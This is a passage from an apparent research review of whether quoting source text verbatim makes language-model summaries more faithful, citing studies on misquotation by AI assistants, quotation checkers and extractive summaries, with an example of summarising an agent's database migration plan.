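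CP-Order and CP-Refine scored 16 to 17 points higher than the first ordinary prompt on the faithfulness checkers. The judge's ratings differed much less, at 1557 against 1502, which on the usual chess scale means winning about 58 percent of comparisons. Part of the checkers' larger gain may therefore come from a bias toward copied text.

The checkers are also unreliable on copied text. On the RAGTruth questions, the two checkers' scores for CP-Order differed by 17 to 20 points for every model. MiniCheck gave three of the four models only 75 or 76 percent, although CP-Order answers consist of complete source sentences, which the source nearly always supports. A bias toward copying can't explain such low scores. CP-Order and CP-Refine scored higher on average than the first ordinary prompt with the judge and both checkers, but the size of the improvement is unclear from these scores.

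Surprisingly, although the checkers scored CP-Link well, the judge rated it below the ordinary prompt that just says to use the text for three of the four models. With Llama 3.1 8B the gap was about 150 rating points, enough for the ordinary prompt to win 70 percent of comparisons. For those three models, CP-Link also got a lower rating for false connections than for altered facts on every set of questions.

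The transitions are a likely cause. If the judge is right, a few connecting words can undo much of the benefit of copying. For example, two statements in the database plan are that the old database will stay in use if the backup check fails and that old records may be deleted. Joining them with "as a result" makes the deletion a consequence of the failed check, which the plan doesn't support. A checker that scores sentences separately could accept most of such an answer.

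CP-Refine produced the most fluent answers on average. Strict copying reduced fluency most for the smallest model, Mistral 7B, where perplexity was 47 with CP-Order and 53 with CP-Link, compared with 27 with the first ordinary prompt and 21 with CP-Refine. The ordinary prompt's average perplexity of 79.9 is misleading because extreme values on one set of questions raised it for two of the models.

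### Training a model to copy

Long and colleagues also trained small models to copy without a special prompt. They collected answers to 365 questions using both the ordinary prompts and the copying methods, then filtered and ranked the answers with automatic checkers and the judge. They trained each model to prefer the best copied answer over the others. When built on Llama 3 8B, the resulting CopyPasteLLM took a median of 84 percent of its words from the source, compared with 55 percent for the original model with an ordinary prompt. Its density was 10.5, compared with 2.7.

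The main test was FaithEval, a benchmark of passages altered to contradict common knowledge, where the correct answer is whatever the passage states. CopyPasteLLM answered correctly 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent for the best competing method and 67.1 percent for the ordinary prompt. On two other base models, it led the best competitor by 12 and 24.5 points. GPT-4o had scored only 47.5 percent on the same benchmark, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily follow the source over what it learned in training.

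These gains are large, but the test doesn't measure the faithfulness of written text, because the model outputs only a single letter, A, B, C or D. The gains show that the model relies on the passage, which should help reduce one cause of unsupported content, filling gaps from background knowledge. The model could still drop qualifiers such as "may" and "unless" when it writes a summary.

The training taught more than copying. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, though not from the part used for testing. Where a correct answer was available, the researchers attached it to the preferred response and attached wrong answers to the other copied responses. On a different benchmark, leaving out this step often lowered accuracy to near that of the untrained model. Leaving out the copied responses also lowered accuracy, so copying did contribute.

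Heavy copying does not ensure high accuracy. A competing method, CoCoLex, took 99 percent of its words from the source, with a density of 50, but its accuracy on FaithEval was 69.2 percent, barely above that of the ordinary prompt. Long and colleagues suspect that it reproduces the passage without selecting what matters.

The benefit of training also depended on how clearly the source answered the question. On a set of biomedical questions, training raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 75.5 to 86.9 percent where experts had readily agreed on the answer, but only from 48.9 to 51.3 percent where they had first disagreed. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell slightly on the latter group. Long and colleagues point out that an ambiguous text may contain no fragment that settles the question.

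### Rewording and reasoning

Yuan and Zhang came closest to testing rewording in summaries by one recent model. They had GPT-4.1 summarize 100 documents from each of eight collections with a plain prompt and with eight more elaborate methods. They also tested o1, o3 and GPT-5, which reason before answering.

They sorted the results into five groups and compared how much each group reworded the source with its score on SummaC, Laban and colleagues' entailment method. The plain prompt, and methods in which the model revises its draft or chooses among several drafts, reworded the least. Methods that first plan the summary or split the document into parts reworded the most and got the lowest SummaC scores. The reasoning models copied a relatively large amount and scored well.

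Four of the five groups used GPT-4.1, so a difference in models can't explain the pattern among those four. But the methods differ in more than wording. One of them first summarizes each part of a document, then uses those short summaries as a guide when writing the final summary from the document. An article about cutting vegetables into thin sticks recommended 2 to 3 inches for cooking and allowed longer pieces for eating raw, but this method's summary gave 2 to 3 inches for all sticks. The short summary that guided it may already have left out the distinction, in which case the final wording didn't cause the error. SummaC might also favor copied sentences, and Yuan and Zhang had people rate only five of the twelve systems.

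In those ratings, people gave GPT-5, a reasoning model, an average of 4.42 out of 5 for faithfulness. The lowest score, 3.98, went to a method in which GPT-4.1 first extracts important sentences and then uses them to help write a summary. Extracting sentences first evidently doesn't guarantee a faithful summary if the model then rewords them. The method also left out a lot, scoring 2.77 for completeness compared with 4.48 for GPT-5, although people found its summaries much more concise. An automatic judge built on a GPT model missed the difference in faithfulness. It scored all five systems between 4.96 and 4.99 and rated the extraction method slightly above GPT-5.

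GPT-5's good result seems to conflict with Vectara's leaderboard, where GPT-5 did worse than many simpler models. The two tests used different articles, prompts, comparison models and scoring methods, so both results may be correct. The amount of reasoning could also matter. When Yuan and Zhang increased GPT-5's reasoning, its AlignScore fell steadily and its SummaC score fell a little, while similarity to the reference summaries hardly changed. They suggest the model starts to elaborate on the source instead of compressing it.

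Their follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Flash had less clear results. On scientific papers, a small thinking budget of 256 tokens raised AlignScore from 0.88 to 0.98, but a larger budget of 1,024 lowered it to 0.75. SummaC scores were highest with the largest budget. Because the two checkers' scores conflict and no people rated these summaries, the experiment doesn't establish that more thinking makes summaries less faithful. The comparison of thinking levels also didn't include a measure of rewording, so it can't show whether a model that thinks longer loses faithfulness by rewording more or just makes more mistakes.

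### Human summaries as a counterexample

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that people can reword more than a model and still write more faithful summaries, which suggests that rewording doesn't always reduce faithfulness. In a blind test, annotators ranked a human-written summary above any given model's in 66 to 90 percent of cases. The human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5 on faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence.

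The human writers also seem to have kept less closely to the source. Their summaries were shorter relative to the source, used a more varied vocabulary and followed its order less. The difference in vocabulary remained when stretches of text of equal length were compared, so the shorter summaries can't account for it. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 research in which Zeweniuk and colleagues describe model summaries as mostly skilled paraphrase and human ones as involving more inference.

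Varied vocabulary doesn't establish new wording, though, because a summary can use many different words and take all of them from the source. Liu and colleagues didn't count copied word sequences. The results are consistent with human writers rewording more and making fewer errors, as they did on CNN/DailyMail when they merged sentences, but confirming this would require measuring coverage or MINT.

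The models may have seen the published human summaries in training, which could distort the comparison, so Liu and colleagues had 81 people write 120 new summaries without help from AI. The human lead in faithfulness grew on all five collections.

Better prompts narrowed the human summaries' lead in faithfulness but didn't remove it. Human summaries won 74 percent of comparisons when the model was given a minimal instruction and 68 percent when it was given a detailed prompt. Their share fell to 65 percent when the model first listed the main claims and their evidence, and to 64 percent when it corrected its own draft. The correction step tended to remove content the model had low confidence in, so some of that gain came from including less in the summary.

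The human advantage in faithfulness was larger for long documents. On SciNews, with language models as judges, it was 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 for the longest third. A plan for a large software project may be as long as a research paper, so tests on short news articles could overestimate how faithful a summary of the plan will be.

### Testing one model at several levels of rewording

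None of these studies had one current model write the same summary at several levels of rewording and then had people judge the versions. Long and colleagues varied the amount of copying within a model but studied answers to questions and used automatic judges. The methods in Yuan and Zhang's experiment changed the model's input and planning as well as the wording of the summary. Liu and colleagues used human judges but compared models with people.

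Such a test would need more judgments than the older ones, because current models make fewer errors. Suppose 97 percent of a model's copied summaries are faithful and 94 percent of its reworded ones. The reworded summaries would then be unfaithful twice as often, 60 times in a thousand instead of 30. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 750 summaries of each kind. Dreyer and colleagues used 600 per setting, which was enough to detect the drops of 10 points or more that they found under the strictest penalty.

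## Is a summary made of quotations always faithful?

A summary made only of quotations can still be unfaithful, even though copying more reduced errors in most of these experiments. A language model can alter a quotation or make one up. A genuine quotation can take on a different meaning without the sentences around it, and a set of clear, genuine quotations can mislead if it leaves out an important passage.

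### Altered and invented quotations

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. Journalists who knew the topics reviewed the answers for *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025). They found eight quotations that the assistant had altered or that did not appear in the cited article. For example, Perplexity quoted the family of the singer Liam Payne as remembering his "kind, loving, and brave soul", but the family had written "funny", not "loving".

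The BBC reports that 13 percent of quotations were faulty. It calculated that figure by dividing the eight faulty quotations by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations, so the rate is too high if some answers had more than one. If the answers averaged two quotations each, the rate would be about 6 percent.

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) was a much larger second study. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of the same four assistants. Journalists evaluated 2,709 answers, of which 1,053 contained direct quotations. The quotations had significant errors in 12 percent of those 1,053 answers. The rate was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot, which also quoted the least. This study counted faulty answers and the first counted faulty quotations, so comparing their rates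 doesn't show whether the assistants had improved.

Some of the errors changed the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet", which turned a statement about the EU's rules into a judgment of Türkiye. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity made up two quotations and reworded a third, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". A reader may be wary of a paraphrase but has little reason to doubt words in quotation marks.

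The journalists also looked for quotations attributed to the wrong person. A Ukrainian minister had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but ChatGPT credited the words to President Zelensky, although the source it cited named the minister.

The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, so they benefit from evidence of errors. The assistants also had to find their own sources on the web, which is harder than quoting from a single document in the prompt. The study is now old, though Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited its figures in July. More recent evidence comes from other kinds of tests.

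In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools the same 102 research articles and asked each for a supporting quotation for every article. Codex gave 100 quotations and Claude Code gave 101, all word for word. NotebookLM also gave 101, but 7 of them dropped or changed words.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and support each claim with a verbatim quotation. The table shows the percentage of quotations that passed their check for four of the models. The check also accepted quotations that differed only in formatting, such as capital letters, or that used an ellipsis:

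| Model | Exact match | Formatting differs | Ellipsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 97.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 23.9 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 66.2 |

Eleven of the 14 models passed at least 94 percent of the time, and the other three were small. But even a strong model may not copy exactly unless it is prompted to. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), models extracted parents' concerns from interview transcripts. The prompt specified the parents' own words but did not explicitly require verbatim quotations. Only 46.9 percent of GPT-5.4's quotations appeared verbatim in the transcripts, compared with 95.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. The test used only ten transcripts, and its language and task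 differed from those of the medical test, so the prompt may not fully explain GPT-5.4's poor result.

### String matching

Altered and invented quotations are the easiest of these errors to catch, because a program can search the source for the quoted words without using a language model or judging meaning. The database plan contains the sentence "Records older than seven years may be deleted." If a summary quotes it with "will" in place of "may", the search finds no match and the program rejects the quotation.

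A strict search also rejects quotations for harmless differences. A PDF may split a word across two lines, or the model may type a different kind of apostrophe. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore ignored hyphenation, line numbers and spacing. When the researchers in the interview study ignored punctuation, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 46.9 to 59.4 percent.

Other relaxations are riskier. Suppose a checker accepts an ellipsis as long as the words on each side of it appear in the source in the same order. It would then accept this quotation from the database plan:

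> "the customer database … may be deleted"

The first three words come from the sentence about the migration and the last three from the sentence about old records. Nothing in the plan suggests that the agent may delete the whole database. A safer rule would forbid ellipses or allow them only within a single sentence, although even there an ellipsis can remove a condition.

Approximate matching has a similar weakness. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that compares research papers and accepts a quotation if its similarity to the source is above 0.6:

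> similarity = 2 × matching words / total words in both texts

If "will" replaces "may" in the plan's eight-word sentence about old records, seven words still match. The similarity is 2 × 7 / 16 = 0.875, so the altered quotation easily passes the threshold. A threshold like this can tolerate errors in scanned text, but it is unsuitable where one word can turn a possibility into a certainty.

The program also has to search the right document. In a longer text for Al Kalbani and colleagues, NotebookLM attributed a sentence to a published article, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. A search of the article alone would expose this error, but a search that included the referee's comments would find a match.

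An exact match shows that the words occur in the source, but not that they support the claim next to them. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the check by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, yet the quotations fully supported only 37 percent of its claims.

### Enforcing exact quotation

Software can also prevent misquotation while the model is writing. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) did this in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* with GopherCite, a question-answering system built on a 280-billion-parameter language model. GopherCite writes a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from that document, separated by special symbols. Once the model begins the quotation, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage from the document.

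Suppose the document is the database plan and the model has written "If the backup check fails, the migration will". The model can only write "stop" next, even if it gives "not" a higher probability. Without this restriction, GopherCite's model quoted perfectly about 75 percent of the time after brief training.

The restriction ensures that a quotation is real but not that it is useful. Menick and colleagues had people judge whether answers were plausible and whether the quotations supported them. They first tested a version of the model that had learned the task only from examples in its prompt. On questions that asked for explanations, 20.7 percent of its answers passed on both counts when the model produced its own quotations under the restriction, and 42.1 percent passed when software instead picked the sentences that best matched the model's answer. Training on human ratings and choosing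 the best of 16 answers raised the figure to 66.9 percent.

Menick and colleagues also warn that a claim with a supporting quotation may still be false, because the document may be wrong or describe a fictional world. This matters less for a plan summary, which only has to be faithful to the plan. The quotation also may not be the reason the model made the claim, since GopherCite writes the claim first and then finds a quotation to go with it.

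The most important warning for summaries is that the model sometimes chose misleading evidence, even from authoritative sources. The training could do little to prevent this because it relied on a second model to predict human ratings. That model was given only the quoted passage, so it could not detect whether the rest of the document changed the meaning.

### Genuine sentences that mislead together

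Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often summaries made entirely of copied text are unfaithful. They studied 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 extractive systems from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Most of the systems copied whole sentences, but some copied shorter fragments. The summaries kept the copied text in the same order as the article.

Two annotators checked each summary against its article for five kinds of problem. Two of these concern coreference, the use of words such as "it", "they" or "that" to refer to something mentioned elsewhere. Two others concern discourse, the way that words such as "but" and "also" connect statements. The annotators found at least one problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3 percent. Some had more than one:

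| Problem | What goes wrong | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | "It" or "that" refers to something different than in the article | 63 | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | "It" or "that" has no clear meaning | 247 | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | Two statements seem connected in a way the article doesn't support | 18 | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A statement lacks the context it needs | 171 | 10.7% |
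| Otherwise misleading | The summary gives a wrong impression in some other way | 79 | 4.9% |

One article about Mount Everest shows four of the five problems. It begins by saying that most climbers who try to reach the top don't succeed, and continues, "But they do leave their trash. Thousands of pounds of it." The next sentence starts with "That's why" and says that a team from the Indian army plans to collect waste from the mountain.

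One system created an incorrect coreference by copying a sentence about unsuccessful climbers and a sentence about an army team but leaving out the text about trash between them. The word "that" in the army sentence originally referred to the trash. Without that text, it refers to the climbers' failure, so the army team seems to be going up because most climbers don't reach the top.

A second system started its summary with "That's why" but left out the reason, an error called incomplete coreference. It also made an incorrect discourse error by placing the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which suggests that the climbers died collecting trash. In the article, they died trying to reach the peak.

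A third system's summary began with "But they do leave their trash". The reader can't tell who "they" are or what "but" contrasts with, so both the coreference and the discourse are incomplete. All the copied text in the three summaries would pass an exact string match against the source.

The same thing can happen in a plan:

> The agent will make a test copy of the customer database. It will then connect to the live database. All records in it will be deleted.

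A summary that quotes only the first and third sentences makes the deletion look harmless, because "it" now seems to mean the test copy. The omitted sentence contains no condition or warning, so a program that selects important sentences might well skip it.

### Which systems had the most problems

The simplest system, which copied the first three sentences of each article, had the fewest problems. Those sentences usually follow on from one another, so a pronoun or a "but" keeps its context. Occasionally the summary needed a fourth sentence to complete the thought.

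The two systems with the most problems were "oracles", which researchers use to find out how well extraction could do at best. An oracle is given the human-written reference summary and picks the parts of the article whose words overlap with it most, as measured by ROUGE. These parts often come from the middle of an article, where sentences depend on earlier ones. One oracle, which picked fragments instead of whole sentences, made the most false connections, and its 100 summaries had more than 100 problems in total.

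An extract's overlap with a good summary is a poor guide to whether it is faithful. A system trained to maximize ROUGE, which measures this overlap, may learn to collect sentences that don't belong together.

Copying the opening suits news articles, which usually put the main points first, but a plan may put an important exception near the end. The first three sentences of such a plan could be clear and still omit the step that a reviewer most needs to see. Copying longer continuous passages would keep more of the context but make the summary longer.

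### Detecting quotations that lost their context

Ordinary faithfulness checkers miss most of these problems. FactCC and DAE, two of the checkers that Ladhak and colleagues used, check sentences or grammatical relations against the source, and a copied sentence matches it perfectly. Their scores correlated only weakly (0.11 and 0.05) with the number of problem types that annotators found in a summary. The best existing measure, BERTScore, reached 0.37.

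Zhang, Wan and Bansal therefore built a detector called ExtEval, which adds up the results of four tests:

- The first test looks for incorrect coreference. A language model groups the expressions that refer to the same thing, once in the source and once in the summary. The test flags an expression that belongs to different groups in the two texts. In the plan above, "it" belongs with the live database in the source but with the test copy in the summary.
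- The second test looks for incomplete coreference. It flags a summary that first mentions something with a pronoun or a phrase like "the team", if the source had introduced it earlier in another way.
- The third test flags a linking word such as "but" when the sentence it needs is missing, and a fragment without the part of the sentence that came before it. It covers both discourse problems.
- The fourth test scores how positive or negative each sentence is, averages the scores for the summary and for the source, and takes the difference.

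The first three tests each give 0 or 1, and the fourth gives a number between 0 and 1. Their total correlated with the human labels at 0.54, which is higher than the other measures but far from reliable. When the first test flagged a problem, it was usually right (28 of 32 cases), but it missed more than half of the 63 summaries in which people had found incorrect coreference.

Once an ambiguous expression has been detected, a program can try to repair it. Zhang, Wan and Bansal wrote a simple one that replaces the expression with the name or description the article first used for the same thing, and it correctly fixed 16 of the 28 summaries. In the plan, the repaired sentence would be "All records in the live database will be deleted." This is clearer and safer than the exact quotation, but it would fail a strict string match. A quotation-only summary could show the change in square brackets,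 as journalists do, though a program would then have to check the bracketed words separately.

### Ambiguity and falsehood

Most of these summaries are arguably unclear rather than false. Incomplete coreference and incomplete discourse are by far the most common problems, and neither adds a statement that the article contradicts. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse make a summary say something that the article doesn't support, and they affect at most 81 of the 1,600 summaries, or 5.1 percent.

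Zhang, Wan and Bansal agree that the incomplete cases are less serious. Their example is a source that reads "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple." The extract "He eats an apple" is correct if the reader takes "he" to mean John and wrong if the reader thinks it means Jack. A careful reader would notice that something is missing and check. With incorrect coreference, the sentences seem to fit together, so the reader has no such reason to check. Incorrect coreference is rarer but probably more dangerous per case.

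The reply is therefore mostly right about the 30.3 percent, but ambiguity can still mislead readers. Somebody who approves plans under time pressure may guess what "it" means without noticing that it could mean something else. We can't learn from the study how often people guess wrong, because the annotators had the article in front of them and were looking for problems. To find out, researchers would have to give people only the summary, ask what they think the source says, and compare their answers with the source.

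The wider definition also makes it misleading to compare the 30.3 percent directly with error rates for abstractive summaries. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite a 2018 result on CNN/DailyMail, in which Cao, Wei and colleagues found that about 30 percent of abstractive summaries were not supported by the article. That figure covers only unsupported content, and the matching figure for extractive summaries is at most 5.1 percent, about one sixth as high.

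The other result is closer in scope, because Pagnoni and colleagues (2021) counted errors of coreference, discourse and grammar as well as wrong names and actions. They found that about 42 percent of abstractive summaries were unfaithful. Their categories still differ from the five used for extractive summaries, so the 12-point difference does not precisely measure how much safer copying is. But both comparisons favor extractive summaries, as do the experiments in which people judged the same model at several levels of copying.

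The rates could differ for other kinds of text. Zhang, Wan and Bansal looked at 23 oracle summaries of medical research papers and found nine problems, three of them incorrect coreference or discourse. This sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that these problems aren't limited to news.

### Misleading selection

Quotations can mislead even when each one is exact and easy to understand. The simplest way is to quote only part of a sentence. If a plan contains the sentence "It would be wrong to assume that the migration is safe", a summary can quote "the migration is safe" and pass an exact string match. Requiring complete sentences prevents this, but the context that reverses the meaning may be in another sentence. If a plan lists "The agent deletes the old backups." under "We considered these steps and rejected them", quoting only the list item makes it look like a step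 the plan recommends.

Where a quotation comes from can matter as much as the sentences next to it. In the EBU study, Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk with quotations from a radio segment without mentioning that the segment was satire. Gemini also altered one of the quotations, but even with exact wording, the reader would still have mistaken the satire for reporting.

In the BBC's test, Perplexity attributed the phrase "passive, slow and disjointed", about the early response to the pandemic in Wales, to the Covid-19 inquiry's report, but the words came from a lawyer for bereaved families. ChatGPT and Copilot described proposed restrictions on assisted dying as "strict" and cited the BBC. That was the view of the politician who had proposed the law, and the assistants left out the opponents the BBC had also quoted. The journalists found 23 cases in which an assistant presented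 an opinion as fact or gave only one side of a debate, equal to 10 percent of the answers that cited the BBC. Not all of these involved direct quotations, so the figure doesn't measure how often the assistants quoted out of context.

Extractive summaries can mislead when the source contains disagreement. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite a 1999 observation by Barzilay and colleagues that extracting similar sentences from several articles can bias a summary toward some of them. They also cite a 2008 thesis in which Cheung found that extracts from opinionated texts didn't convey how divided the opinions were.

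Whether a selection is misleading is partly a matter of judgment. Of the 1,600 summaries in the study by Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 149 seemed misleading to at least one annotator in some way other than coreference or discourse. The two annotators agreed on only 79 of these, even though each had reviewed the other's objections before giving a final answer. The 4.9 percent in the table counts only those 79; counting all 149 would raise the rate to 9.3 percent.

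Automatic detection is also weakest for misleading selection. The only part of ExtEval aimed at this problem compares the tone of the summary with that of the source, and its correlation with the human labels was 0.14. Comparing tone may reveal that a summary quotes only the praise from a mixed review, but it is unlikely to reveal a missing technical detail.

The twelve-step plan from earlier shows how serious such an omission can be. A summary could quote the eleven short passages exactly and leave out step 9, the only one that may change the live database. It would cover 92 percent of the steps without a misquotation, an unclear pronoun or a noticeable change of tone, but a reviewer would probably conclude that the agent won't touch the live database. The quotations don't reveal the mistake, so a person or program can find it only by reading the omitted step in the plan.

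## What does quotation cost the reader, and what does it save?

Quotation makes a text longer and often leaves readers to draw the conclusion themselves, but it makes each statement easier to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) measured both effects in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*. They had GPT-4 answer the same questions at several levels of rewording, asked people to rate the answers, and timed how long those people took to check the citations.

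### Five levels of rewording

Coverage, density and MINT all count copied words. Worledge and colleagues instead sort answers by the logical relation between a sentence (u) and the passages it cites (Q). The examples in this table answer the question "What happens if the backup check fails?" using the database plan.

| Level | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | u is a passage from the source | If the backup check fails, the migration will stop and the old database will stay in use. |
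| Quoted | Q and u imply each other, and u contains Q word for word | In that case, "the migration will stop and the old database will stay in use". |
| Paraphrased | Q and u imply each other, in different words | A failed backup check halts the transfer and keeps the existing database in service. |
| Entailed | Q implies u, but u may contain less | A failed backup check halts the transfer. |
| Abstractive | Q implies only part of u | A failed backup check halts the transfer until Sunday. |

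A sentence at any level except the abstractive one is faithful by definition, as long as any quotations keep their original meaning. A model can still fail to write at the level it aims for, for example by adding an unsupported detail to an answer that should be entailed by the source. An entailed sentence can also leave out something the reader needs.

A quotation-only summary belongs at the extractive or quoted level. A quote-backed summary, which rewords the source and shows each claim with the verbatim passage said to support it, corresponds to the paraphrased and entailed levels.

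The 480 questions were ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third grader, questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages, and medical questions. GPT-4 wrote each quoted answer ten times, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks. On average, 82 percent of the words were quoted, and a quotation was 14.5 words long. GPT-4 then revised the quoted answer into the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions without seeing the sources again, so they all started from the same passages. The extractive version was a list of longer snippets that contained those passages.

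Two more systems worked differently. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and Google's Vertex software then looked for supporting passages. The other was the public version of Google Gemini in August and September 2024. Thirty-one trained annotators rated how fluent and useful the answers were and checked each sentence's citations.

### Length and usefulness

The quoted answers averaged 57 words, the paraphrased ones 60 and the entailed ones 33. Rewording alone therefore saved no space. The entailed answers were shorter because they dropped some of the information and combined the rest.

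Fluency and usefulness both rose as the answers became more abstractive. Quoted answers were already much more useful than lists of snippets, which contained a lot of irrelevant text. Paraphrasing added a small gain, and the entailed answers added a larger one. Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness rose by over 200 percent in total, but the annotators used a scale from 1 to 3, on which a rating can rise by at most 200 percent. The researchers may have rescaled the ratings before comparing them.

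Their analysis of the quoted answers is more informative. About a quarter of those they sampled got less than the top rating for usefulness, and the researchers sorted these by what was wrong. An answer could have more than one problem:

| Type of question | Too long | Unsuitable style | Premises without the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 37.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Explain to a third grader | 43.6% | 71.8% | 7.7% |
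| Facts from several passages | 62.5% | 0% | 52.5% |
| Medical questions | 80% | 0% | 8% |

One question asked whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, are from the same country. The quoted answer gave the directors and their nationalities in four quotations totaling 54 words, but never answered the question. The paraphrased answer took 84 words and didn't answer it either. The entailed answer began with "No" and explained in 21 more words that one director was Argentine and the other British.

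When the question asked for an explanation a third grader could understand, style was the main problem, because sources rarely contain a passage written for the intended reader. An answer about how the Episcopal Church makes decisions quoted the words "bicameral" and "synodical", which few children know.

Some failures had other causes, such as a search that found no relevant source. In one case the model had the right source but picked the wrong sentence. When asked who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, it quoted a sentence that included the words "she had a recurring role" but didn't name the actress.

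When a quoted answer fell short of the top rating for usefulness, the paraphrased version got the top rating 65 percent of the time and the entailed version 90 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because some quoted answers got low ratings by chance and would tend to score higher if rated again. The difference between 65 and 90 percent is more reliable, since this effect raises both figures. It suggests that much of the benefit comes from being free to leave things out and draw conclusions.

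### Errors in the reworded examples

The examples Worledge and colleagues use to show the value of rewording also contain small errors. The entailed answer about the films cites three of the four passages but omits the one that gives Enrique Dawi's nationality, so a reader who follows the citations finds only a quotation describing his film as Argentine. The paraphrased version adds that Dawi was "recognized for his contributions", which none of the quotations mention.

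A medical answer has a more serious problem. Its source recommends a blood test for people with diabetes at least twice a year "or as often as he recommends", where "he" is the doctor. The entailed answer keeps "at least twice a year" but drops the alternative, which turns the recommendation into a fixed minimum. The explanation for a third grader changed the Episcopal Church's "emphasis on shared authority" into a claim that its members work together "to make sure everyone agrees", but people can share authority and still settle a question by majority vote.

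GPT-4 wrote these answers in 2024, and a current model might avoid such mistakes. But it would still have to select what to drop each time it shortened a passage, whereas quoting the whole sentence keeps the condition automatically.

### Checking time

Worledge and colleagues timed how long each annotator took to decide whether the cited passages supported everything in a sentence. They divided each time by that annotator's average for quoted sentences, so that slow and fast readers counted equally.

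Paraphrased sentences took over 40 percent longer to check than quoted ones. The two versions had nearly the same length and number of citations, so the new wording probably accounts for most of the extra time. A reader who checks a paraphrase has to compare two wordings and decide whether they mean the same thing.

Entailed and abstractive sentences took longer still to check. Sentences from the system that added citations afterwards took the longest, up to three times as long as quoted sentences. That result is weaker evidence about the effect of rewording, because this system's cited sentences had an average of 3.14 citations each, compared with 1.19 for the quoted answers. But the number of citations doesn't fully explain the checking times, because Gemini never gave more than one per sentence, and its sentences also took longer to check than the quoted, paraphrased, entailed and abstractive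 ones.

Quotation saves readers effort only if the quoted words are guaranteed to be exact. Annotators were instructed to trust that every quotation was exact, so they only had to check whether it was out of context. Without this assurance, readers would have to compare the quotation with the source word by word, or at least decide whether to. An automatic string match could provide the same assurance.

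In this study, entailed answers were 42 percent shorter than quoted ones, but checking a whole answer took about as long or longer because each sentence took more time. This comparison covers only answers in which every sentence had a citation, and the results varied a lot.

### Full and partial support

Worledge and colleagues measured citation precision and coverage. Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence. Coverage is the share of sentences whose citations support every claim, and is unrelated to the coverage that measures copied words. Suppose a summary of the database plan cites the sentence about Saturday night for the statement "The migration is on Saturday and will take an hour." The citation is precise, but the statement isn't fully supported because the plan doesn't give a duration.

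Precision stayed between 95 and 100 percent for the quoted, paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions, while full support fell. The last column of the table uses the researchers' counts to work out how often a sentence had a citation but not full support:

| Version | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences with full support | Cited sentences without full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 1.19 | 90% | 3% |
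| Paraphrased | 1.33 | 89% | 8% |
| Entailed | 1.90 | 85% | 12% |
| Abstractive | 1.75 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-4, citations added later | 3.14 | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini | 1.00 | 17% | 44% |

The last column matters most to a reader. About two thirds of the failures in quoted answers were sentences with no citation at all, which are easy to see. Most failures in paraphrased and entailed answers were sentences whose citations supported only part of what they claimed. To find these, a reader has to open the cited passage and compare it with the whole sentence. Such hidden failures were about four times as common among the cited sentences of entailed answers as among those of quoted answers. But entailed answers had far fewer sentences, so their total number of hidden failures was only about twice as high.

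The researchers reviewed a sample of 1,383 citations in quoted answers and found only 3 imprecise ones, all of them quotations taken out of context. For example, an answer about property rights in India quoted a statement from a multiple-choice question, where readers had to judge whether it was correct. In entailed answers, 23 of 998 citations were imprecise, usually because the cited passage was less specific than the claim.

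### Copying in search engines

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found a conflict between accurate citations and useful answers. The study put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, which write answers with citations to web pages. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported their sentence.

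Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5 percent) but the lowest rating for usefulness (4.34 out of 5), while YouChat had the least accurate citations (63.6 percent) and the highest rating (4.62). Across the four services, the correlation between citation accuracy and usefulness was −0.96, but it is calculated from only four pairs of averages, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points.

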